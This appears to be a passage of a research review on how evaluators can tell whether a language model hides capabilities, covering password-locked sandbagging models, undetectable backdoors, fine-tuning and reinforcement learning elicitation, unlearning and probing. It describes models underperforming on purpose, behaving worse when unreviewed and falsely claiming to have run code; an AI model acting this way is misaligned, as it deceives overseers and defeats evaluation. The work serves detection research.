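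Training was the most effective method, and one correct demonstration of the right task was enough to restore the performance of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. The team fine-tuned each model it had time for on a single correct demonstration of a task. This raised Cedar's scores so much that the team became almost certain the model was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

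The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging. The reference model gained 10 percentage points on some of the reasoning puzzles, and Baobab gained 10 on difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. A large gain after training is therefore evidence of sandbagging but not proof. It also does not measure how much the model was hiding, since Oak's password raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, much less than the demonstration did.

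The task used for the demonstration also mattered. Training Cedar on one task usually improved it on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. The broad unlocking that Greenblatt and colleagues saw may therefore not occur in a model that underperforms on just one kind of task. An evaluator who can't produce a correct demonstration of the task she is worried about could miss the ability.

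Taylor and colleagues tested only one blue team on ten models, five of them from a trial game, so their results don't give a general error rate for audits. In the trial, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the three harmless ones. The trial was easier because one of the sandbagging models sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

### Why more tests may not help

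More tests help only if some of them contain the input that matters. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many an evaluator needs if a rare trigger changes a model's behaviour. If each randomly chosen test has a probability ε of containing the trigger, she needs at least

ln(1/η) / ε

tests to reduce the probability of missing it to η. For a trigger that occurs in one test prompt in a million, she needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of finding it. With 10,000 tests, her chance is about 1%. Choosing each test in the light of earlier answers doesn't improve her odds if the triggers are scattered at random.

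A password can be much rarer than one in a million. There are about 209 billion (26⁸) strings of eight lower-case letters, and the evaluator may not know that the password has eight letters or even that one exists.

A long run of tests without a surprise is good evidence that surprises are rare among prompts like the ones tested. But they may be common among the prompts that users send. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that a company tests mostly in dry weather and sells to someone who lives in a snowy region. Nobody has hidden anything, but the test record provides very little evidence of how the car will perform for its owner.

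Testing cannot feasibly reveal some hidden behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can alter any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. The two classifiers still give different outputs for some inputs.

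Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that an evaluator who sees only behaviour can't detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. He reasons that a model that can tell two inputs apart can still respond to both in the same way, as a weaker model would, but a model that can't tell them apart can't imitate a stronger model that responds to them differently. Success on a suitable test can therefore show that a model can tell two inputs apart, but failure doesn't show that it can't unless the evaluator assumes the model is cooperating.

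This result covers only sandbagging models that imitate a weaker model exactly, and Cedar's imitation was not exact. Mahran also treats a model's output as fixed by its input and random seed, and leaves open whether a real model could work out which answers to give. But on his argument, asking harder questions is not enough to solve the problem, because a model that can answer them can also give a weaker model's answers to them.

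### What this means for the three views

These experiments are a serious problem for the record view. After the first phase of the audit, the blue team had no good reason in its record to think Cedar was more capable than the small model it imitated. On the record view, the team could have reported Cedar's scores without making any mistake. But the team did make a mistake when it judged that Cedar was not hiding anything, because that was a judgement about what Cedar would do under other conditions.

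A defender of the record view can reply that the red team had a longer record, which included tests with the password, and that Cedar's hidden ability was just its success in those tests. This reply explains how the red team knew about the ability, but it again implies that a test can give a model an ability without changing its weights.

The dispositional view handles these cases easily. A password is an input, so Cedar's input-output profile includes the good answers it gives when the password is present, while Yew's profile has no such answers. The two models can therefore differ in capability even if an evaluator who doesn't know the password gets much the same results from both.

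Taylor and colleagues required that a password give no information about how to do the task, unlike a dictionary in the prompt, which might supply the ability. So if Cedar writes a working program after reading a meaningless string, the skill must come from Cedar.

So password-locked models show that a model's test record does not determine its input-output profile. They don't show that models with the same profile can differ in capability, because a locked model and the weak model it imitates have different profiles. The experiments are also compatible with the mechanism view, since the two models have different weights. Choosing between the dispositional and mechanism views would require two models that give the same outputs for every possible input.

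Cedar and the small model would be such a pair if Cedar imitated it perfectly and had no password. But researchers would then lose their usual way of checking that Cedar was hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagging model to do at least 10 percentage points better with its password on at least one task, to confirm that it had not lost the ability. This method works only if some input brings the ability out, so it can't produce the case on which the two views disagree.

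### Do locked models resemble natural cases?

Locked models are of practical interest mainly because similar cases occur naturally. Some models do worse than they could because of an apparently irrelevant feature of the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The user's stated education had an effect much like a password's, though nobody had intended it to.

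Greenblatt and colleagues think natural cases may be harder to unlock than their password-locked models. A password-locked model may follow a simple rule, whereas other models may underperform for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The strong answers may also be unusually easy to elicit because the researchers trained the model to give them. And the weak answers came from a model that had learned to imitate the strong ones, so they were sometimes good enough for reinforcement learning to reward.

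Most locked models start out with the ability and learn to hide it later. This might also matter, since such late training may make only superficial changes. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers, locking some from the start of training and others at the end. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same performance, though the total was still small. This suggests that late locking makes elicitation look somewhat easier than it otherwise would, at least in a simple task.

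Taylor and colleagues also point out that their red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so the models did not have to work out when to do so. A model that sandbagged to pursue some goal might have to reason about this in writing, where an evaluator could catch it. But it might also adapt to elicitation, for example by doing well in training and then underperforming elsewhere. Sandbagging in other models may therefore be easier to detect than it was in the audit, but training on one demonstration may not overcome it as easily.

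In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a less artificial case, language models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, or give false information, but they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge and that their training suppresses it. The developers trained them this way for censorship, not for research on elicitation.

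The researchers tried several methods on 90 questions. The most reliable were presenting the question as plain text for the model to continue instead of as a chat, adding worked examples to the prompt, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty. These methods increased the number of truthful answers, but none eliminated false ones. The results support the broad finding that prompting and training can bring out suppressed knowledge, but they don't show the near-complete recovery that a single demonstration often achieved with password-locked models.

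The two kinds of experiment also differ in how they show that a model has an ability. With a password, researchers can show that a model has an ability that never appears in ordinary tests. Casademunt and colleagues had no password, so they relied on occasional correct answers and preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused. This approach can't identify a natural case in which the knowledge never appears, because without other evidence the model would look just like one that had never learned the facts.

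## Whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates one

Success after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show what the original model could do, because fine-tuning produces a different model and enough training can teach a network almost anything. A network with random weights cannot translate Welsh, but it could become a good translator if developers trained it on enough Welsh and English text. Fine-tuning can still separate some models that look alike in tests. For example, one may start to answer correctly after ten examples while another needs ten thousand, though this difference doesn't prove that the first model already knew the answers.

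### What a tuned model can tell us about the original

On a strict view, a fine-tuned model's success at a task is evidence only about the fine-tuned model. Harding and Sharadin partly agree. They count the tuned model as a second model because they see no difference in kind between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from its weights. So, on their view, nothing the tuned model does can make it true that the original had the ability.

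Although fine-tuning changes a model, success afterwards can be evidence that the original model had the capability. Developing a photographic film changes it chemically, but the picture still shows what light fell on the film earlier, because the same chemicals produce no picture on unexposed film. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest that if fine-tuning a model to succeed takes very little computing power compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the capability. They add that the computing power needed might measure how hard the capability is to elicit.

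A model's success after a little fine-tuning isn't always good evidence that it already had the capability, because some things are quick to teach. A developer can teach a model an invented telephone number in a few training steps, even though the model didn't know the number before. Whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or created one depends on how much the training added compared with how much the task requires.

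This suggests treating latency as a matter of degree. The less that training has to add before the model shows a capability, the more latent that capability is. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, by contrast, counts any capability that needs training as absent, whether the training takes one example or a billion.

### How little training is enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how much fine-tuning adds by the number of weights it was allowed to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained weights grew, across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

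Fine-tuning that changes only a hundred 16-bit weights can add at most 200 bytes of information, about two lines of text. That is far too little to teach a difficult subject from scratch, so most of what the model needs for a hard task must already have been in the original weights.

The result is less striking if much of the gap comes from answers in the wrong format, because an evaluator could have seen the ability by reading those answers.

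The same small set of training examples can also improve reasoning in one model and fail to in another. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a model with 32 billion weights. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, although they became better at predicting solutions they had not trained on. All the models trained on the same 29 solutions, so the difference must come from the models.

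But this doesn't show that the large model could already reason, because it may just have learned faster. A clever student who has never seen chess can learn the rules in an afternoon. To rule this out, one would have to check whether the model learns other things of similar difficulty just as quickly.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this kind of comparison, though they studied tendencies rather than abilities. They trained a random share of the weights in an adapter (a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay fixed) and measured how much of a behaviour the model learned compared with training the whole adapter. For one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out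 in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's weights trainable, the model reached 64% of the fully trained level for false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. All three results come from the same model, so how quickly it learns in general can't explain the difference.

Kane and colleagues also built five models with hidden bad habits, such as failing to warn users of danger when the prompt implied that nobody would review the reply. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from versions without the habits, but training 5% of the weights could. The difference disappeared when they trained too many of the weights, because every model then learned the behaviour, or too few, because none did. The method therefore depends on choosing a share of weights at which the models differ. They have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

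### Counting what training adds in bits

The number of examples or trained weights is a crude measure, since one example may teach much more than another. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count information instead. They start from a model's loss on an example, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 if that probability is 50%, 2 if it is 25%, and 0.2 if it is about 87%. The excess description length, or EDL, is

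EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example just before the model trains on it, ℓ₂ is the loss on the second just before the model trains on that, and so on. L is the average loss of the final model on new examples of the same kind.

Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the answers one at a time, using a code with shorter messages for answers the model gives a higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The sum in brackets is the total length of her messages. The amount subtracted is the total length she would need to send n new answers using the final model. The difference is the information the model gained from training that helps with new questions.

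Suppose a model trains on ten examples. Its loss is 2 bits on the first, 0.3 on the second and 0.2 on each of the other eight, and its final loss on new examples is also 0.2. The losses total 3.9 bits, and subtracting 10 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 1.9 bits. Another model needs 100 examples, over which its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2. Its average loss is 1.1 bits, so the total is 110, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 90 bits. Both models start at 2 bits and finish at 0.2, so comparing their scores before and after training would not distinguish them, although training had to add nearly fifty times as much information to the second.

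A low EDL means little unless the model has improved. A model whose loss stays at 2 bits throughout training has an EDL of zero because it has learned nothing. Donoway and colleagues therefore compare the information absorbed with how much the model improves. When training elicits an ability, they expect each further example to add less than the one before. Greenblatt and colleagues saw something like this in one experiment on locked models, where 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. When training teaches an ability, the amount added per example may rise at first, because some examples are of little use until the model has seen others.

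The best evidence for this distinction comes from experiments that change a model's earlier training. Donoway and colleagues report that after they taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, further training could elicit a task the model would otherwise have had to learn. This prior teaching cut the information needed for the task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers knew the model had the skill because they had taught it.

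### Selecting a rule the model already has

A single example can be enough if it only has to select a rule. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of answer is wanted, and a model that can already add needs no more examples. If a model treats 16 rules as equally likely and each gives a different answer, one answer identifies the right rule and so removes 4 bits of uncertainty (2⁴ = 16). The model can then apply that rule to every later question.

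Donoway and colleagues also claim that a yes-or-no answer can carry many bits about the rule. This is true of an unlikely answer, but on average a yes-or-no answer can't carry more than 1 bit. For example, if only one of the 16 rules gives "yes", then "yes" identifies the rule and carries 4 bits, but "no" is much more likely and carries only about 0.09 bits.

A model needs more information to learn a rule it doesn't already favour. Suppose a model knows about codes that shift every letter by the same number of places. There are 25 of these, so the training examples must supply about 4.6 bits to pick one out. A code that scrambles the alphabet arbitrarily is one of about 4 × 10²⁶, so the examples must supply about 88 bits, however good the model is at using codes. Saying that a capability was "already there" may therefore mean only that the right rule was one of a few that a little training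 would select.

### Why the training algorithm matters

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the examples. For instance, the learning rate sets how much each example changes the weights. At a high rate, a model's loss might drop after one example, while at a very low rate the same model might need a hundred. One model could therefore produce both of the results above, 1.9 bits and 90 bits.

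Donoway and colleagues see this dependence on the learning algorithm as a feature, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn. They recommend using the same algorithm throughout a comparison. But the dependence also means that a model has a degree of latency only relative to a way of training it, just as how easy a tin is to open depends on the tool.

Taking the lowest EDL that any algorithm gives would not avoid this, because an algorithm could respond to the first example by replacing all the weights with those of a model that can already do the task. If the loss is 2 bits on the first example and 0.2 bits on each later one, the EDL for ten examples is 1.8 bits, even if the original weights were random. By this standard, nearly every capability would be highly latent in every model. We therefore have to exclude algorithms that already contain the ability, just as we exclude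 prompts that contain the answer, and there may be no sharper rule for algorithms than there is for prompts.

The input-output profile doesn't fix how latent a capability is either. Kim's rescaled transformer matched the original on every input but learned less well, so the EDL of two such models could differ. On the dispositional view, the models differ only in what they could become. Some models may often learn quickly because they already contain the right circuits, as a defender of the mechanism view may say, but a low EDL doesn't show this because it doesn't measure how a model improved.

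### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

A similar dispute concerns models that developers train to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. This often raises scores substantially. The training may add reasoning ability, or it may make the model more reliably use an ability it already had.

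Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts would probably fail it on an ordinary test, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

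Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but that the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that this kind of training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had not given them new ways of reasoning. Training on solutions from a stronger model raised scores at every number of attempts, so the researchers concluded that it did add something new.

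Allowing many attempts also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. Someone who guesses among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed multiple-choice questions from their tests of visual reasoning and read the solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems. A base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. Programming tasks showed the same pattern, and a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of software tests. Their evidence that the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions is weaker, because it comes from only two problems.

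Other studies have found the same crossover. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-weight model's score by 2.1 percentage points when the model had one attempt, but lowered it by 3.4 points when it had 64. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to training that leads a model away from rare correct solutions.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues reply that a model may have gained something from training even if its score at 256 attempts falls. In typical training, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's estimated success rate on that problem is 1/8, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can hardly improve the score at 256 attempts, but it narrows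 the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment on a model with 7 billion weights, the score at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while the score with one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%.

During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, it scored higher than the base model on difficult tests with 256 attempts.

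But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 about 77% of the time. If training raised that chance to 1%, the problem would probably look newly solvable, although the base model would very likely have solved it in 3,000 attempts. The gains from Chen and colleagues' full method are also small. At 256 attempts, it beat the base model by no more than 0.4 percentage points on three of four benchmarks. Its 10-point gain on the fourth, a mathematics competition, was three problems out of 30.

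*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores at both 1 and 256 attempts for three model families. Its method also uses a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the base model's limit. Yue and colleagues could accept this result, because any new capability may have come from the teacher.

It is harder to tell whether training reveals a capability or creates one when it improves only the individual steps of a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new chains of reasoning out of steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, and has an 8% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training raises its success on each step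 to 80%, it solves the problem on 33% of attempts. This could be described as sharpening an existing capability, because the model could already do every step, or as creating a new one, because it could hardly ever solve the whole problem.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that training elicits a capability if it raises the probability of behaviour the model could already produce within practical limits on sampling, search and training. Training creates a capability if it brings new behaviour within those limits. They don't ask whether an output was possible at all, because almost no output is strictly impossible.

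Their analysis also shows how much reinforcement learning can raise a model's success rate without any new source of solutions. In the idealised version, training rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A 0.1% chance of success becomes 96%, while a one-in-a-million chance becomes only about 2%. The second change counts as creating a capability if the base model was allowed 256 attempts, but as revealing one if it was allowed ten million.

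Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts to allow. The rest is a factual question about how many attempts a base model would need to match a trained one, and the answer seems to vary. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model on problems it can already solve, but may bring out new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model at every number of attempts.

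### What comes back after unlearning

If a model can do something after training that the training material could not have taught it, the ability or knowledge must have come from the original weights. Research on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, has found such cases. In 2023, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* found that training could stop a small model from writing stories with a twist, but further training easily brought the ability back.

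In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers trained a model to forget some news articles, then trained it on ordinary instructions and replies, which were unlikely to contain the news. Its score on questions about the articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. The model had also become worse at answering questions in general, so part of the rise could come from recovering that broader skill. But its score on news it was supposed to remember rose only from 51.6 to 53.8, which suggests most of the rise came from knowledge the unlearning had suppressed.

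The new material can be about a different subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Deeb and Roger that training on subjects such as chemistry could restore a model's knowledge of business. The paper's own experiments suggest that similar sentence structure helps restore knowledge more than a similar topic does.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), retraining restored the forgotten knowledge, but lighter interventions, such as storing the weights at lower precision, did not. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would probably count that knowledge as absent. That seems wrong if the knowledge returns after training on unrelated text, because the text can't have supplied it.

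When the new training covers the same kind of material, researchers need a comparison, because in the sandbagging audit even some harmless models improved after training. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people and used unlearning to remove some of these facts. He then retrained the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half. One invented person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so the retraining could not have taught the models the answers. For comparison, he gave the same retraining to models that had never learned the facts.

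Kaleem picked the unlearning methods that had stopped the models from giving the right answers without doing too much other damage. After one of these methods, a randomly chosen forgotten person showed a larger gain than one from the never-taught model about 82% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. After another, the figure was about 60%, so some knowledge seems to have remained, but the evidence is weaker. The unlearned models also gave the correct city a much lower probability than the never-taught models did. A model that has never heard of someone has no reason to treat her true birthplace as especially unlikely.

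Fast relearning is easier to interpret than slow relearning. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators after unlearning with generators retrained without the relevant images. The unlearned generators recovered more than the retrained ones on photographs of celebrities, but less on handwritten digits. So unlearning can leave a model harder to retrain than one that never had the knowledge, and slow relearning doesn't show that no knowledge remains.

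We also can't infer much about each fact from how quickly a whole model recovers. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge remained. This measure predicted fairly well how many training steps a model needed to recover, but not which facts would return. The paper suggests that retraining on a few facts restores a route that many facts share.

These arguments work best for arbitrary facts. They work less well for a skill such as multiplication, because a model can learn a general method from the fine-tuning examples and apply it to new problems. Success on problems outside the fine-tuning data therefore doesn't show that the skill was latent. To find out whether it was, an evaluator needs a second model that lacks the skill but learns equally well. This is rarely available for the largest models, because making one could mean repeating the original training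 without everything that might have taught the skill.

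## How far inspecting a model's internals can settle the matter

An evaluator who has no second model for comparison may still have the weights of the model she is testing. Together with the architecture and the sampling rule, the weights fix the probability of every output the model could give, so in one sense she already has all the facts, but she can't read them off the weights. She can run the model on a prompt, which adds one more result to the test record, or she can look at several billion unlabelled numbers. Nobody has a method for deriving a list of a large model's capabilities from its weights.

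Interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, offers partial methods. They can show that a model contains a piece of information, that it uses that information, or that it could act on it if something inside the model were different. Each of these findings needs a different kind of evidence.

### Observing activations and changing them

The blue team in the sandbagging audit used probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. To build one, a researcher runs the model on examples with known answers, such as true and false statements, and saves the activations at one layer. She trains the classifier to predict the answers from those activations, usually with a simple weighted sum, and tests it on new examples. If it predicts those answers well, that layer contains information about them in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. But the model may not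 use that information.

Steering changes a model's activations as it runs. A researcher might run the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, take the average difference between the two sets of activations, and add some multiple of that difference to the activations while the model works on a new request. If the model now refuses, the addition was enough to cause a refusal.

Other interventions replace part of the computation. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, and patching overwrites it with the value it had on another prompt. Suppose a model answers 23 + 34 with 57 and 50 + 34 with 84. If copying a few activations from the second run into the first changes the first answer to 84, those activations carry information about the first number in the sum, and later layers use it.

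*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such evidence using a ladder of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest question is whether two things occur together. The next is whether changing the first changes the second, and the highest is whether changing the first would have made a difference in a particular case. Evidence that answers a lower question does not by itself answer a higher one. The table applies this approach to refusals.

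| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts whether the model will refuse | Information about refusal is present at that layer | Whether the model uses it |
| Steering makes the model refuse | The change is enough to cause refusals on the prompts tested | Whether the model's ordinary refusals come about in this way |
| Ablating a component stops the refusals | The component affects refusals on the prompts tested | Whether it is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for other prompts |

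In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. For example, researchers may call some components "the circuit" for a behaviour after showing only that altering them changes the behaviour.

A claim about an undisplayed capability doesn't always need the strongest evidence. If steering gets a model to solve problems it otherwise fails, the important question is whether the numbers added to its activations could have supplied the solutions. We may not need to know whether the model ever works that way without steering.

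### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

Some of the best evidence that a model's internals can reveal more than its outputs comes from tests of factual knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions, such as who someone is married to or which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. If the correct answer had not come up, they added it to the list.

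Gekhman and colleagues then scored every answer on the list in four ways. Three scores used only the model's output probabilities: how likely the model was to write the answer, the same figure adjusted for length, and how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth came from a probe on the model's activations after it read the question and the answer. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every wrong one and calculated the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher.

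One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 attempts, the model never wrote "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. The published example has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" score ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

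The probe beat the best output-based score for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This fell to 7.2% when the researchers also excluded questions where the model had produced the correct answer in other words or had at least a 1% probability of writing the correct answer.

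This is evidence of recognition more than recall. The probe used activations from a model that had just read the correct answer, so the model did not have to produce it. Someone who can't name the capital of Burkina Faso may still pick it out of a list. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer. So the results support the claim that the weights contain these facts, but they don't show that the model can answer the questions.

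The ranking also came from the model and the probe together. The researchers trained the probe on other questions and took care that it learned nothing about the tested facts, so it could not have supplied them. But when asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, the model alone gave "True" the same probability as it did for "BMW Group".

### Hidden from the text but not from the probabilities

A model's output probabilities are part of its input-output profile. If they show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones, only someone who reads just the text will miss that knowledge.

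Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most "hidden knowledge" is of this kind. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from the given premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. But a probe scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time.

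The model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well. The lead of "yes" over "no" was larger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time, but "yes" always scored higher than "no". When the researchers counted an answer as "yes" only if the lead was above about 2.9, accuracy rose to 81%. They chose this threshold using logical structures that were not in the test. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the scores so that "yes" no longer always scored higher.

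In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from about 8 percentage points to less than 1. An evaluator who can see output probabilities may therefore gain little from looking inside the model, at least on yes-or-no questions like these. This result does not explain away Gekhman and colleagues' finding, because their probe outperformed output-based scores. But its advantage was smallest for Llama, where asking the model whether an answer was true worked comparatively well.

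### What a probe is reading

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. If the classifier is powerful enough, it can learn the task on its own and use the activations only as a record of the input. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't already contain these labels, so a probe that predicts them well is memorising them, and a high score on the real task is then little evidence of what the model knows.

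Villuri and colleagues also compared probes with predictions made from the visible text alone. When they asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did for a model with 4 billion weights. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing among four finished answers. A probe picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice and 35 for a method that used only surface features, such as length and whether the text contained a final answer.

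Even on the logic task, a probe scored 82% when the model had read only the conclusions, because many of the invalid ones were implausible in themselves. When the invalid conclusions kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the probe scored 59% without the premises and 92% with them. That difference is much better evidence that the model was judging whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

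A probe may also be measuring how hard a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. The other model's activations usually worked about as well, since pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. So probes on factual questions detect only a small amount of information particular to the model.

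### Interventions that bring out a hidden ability

Interventions avoid some of these difficulties because their evidence is a change in what the model outputs. The Elicitation Game had found that steering failed on password-locked models, but Le and colleagues showed that this depended on the kind of steering. The usual kind adds a fixed amount along some direction in the activations. Their method, called reference-grafting, sets the position along that direction to the value it has when the model performs at full strength. In symbols, it replaces the activations h with

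h − (h·v)v + tv

where v is the direction, h·v is the current position along it and t is the full-strength value.

In one model with 1.5 billion weights, the position was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about +31, roughly 61% of the way between the two, and then rose sharply. Moving the position to zero was usually not enough to raise accuracy, and adding a fixed amount can easily fall short for the same reason.

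Reference-grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered about as much, but reference-grafting left the weights unchanged. The same intervention along a random direction recovered almost nothing. The researchers set the same values for every question, so those values could not have contained the answers to particular questions, and the answers must have come from the weights. On three locked models from the Elicitation Game, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap.

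The subject of the questions made little difference. A direction the researchers found using school science questions also brought out withheld answers about hazardous biology. But the cause of the underperformance mattered a great deal. A direction from a model instructed to underperform recovered about 0% in a model fine-tuned to do so.

The method's main limitation is that it needs examples of the model performing at full strength. Le and colleagues could produce these examples because they had the passwords, but an auditor usually can't. Without the password, the researchers' best substitute recovered only about 28% of the gap on hazardous subjects. Most of the success therefore came from models that an input could already unlock, so it doesn't show that steering would find an ability that no prompt brings out.

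Reference-grafting is the form of steering that failed on Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models. On a circuit-broken model from the Elicitation Game, it seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter scored highest. When the model wrote freely, the recovery was 35%, and much of the text was incoherent.

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) explain why the same change can work at one layer and fail at another. In their account, early layers record that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer. Changing the record fails at too early a layer, because the model overwrites the change, and at too late a layer, because the answer is already determined.

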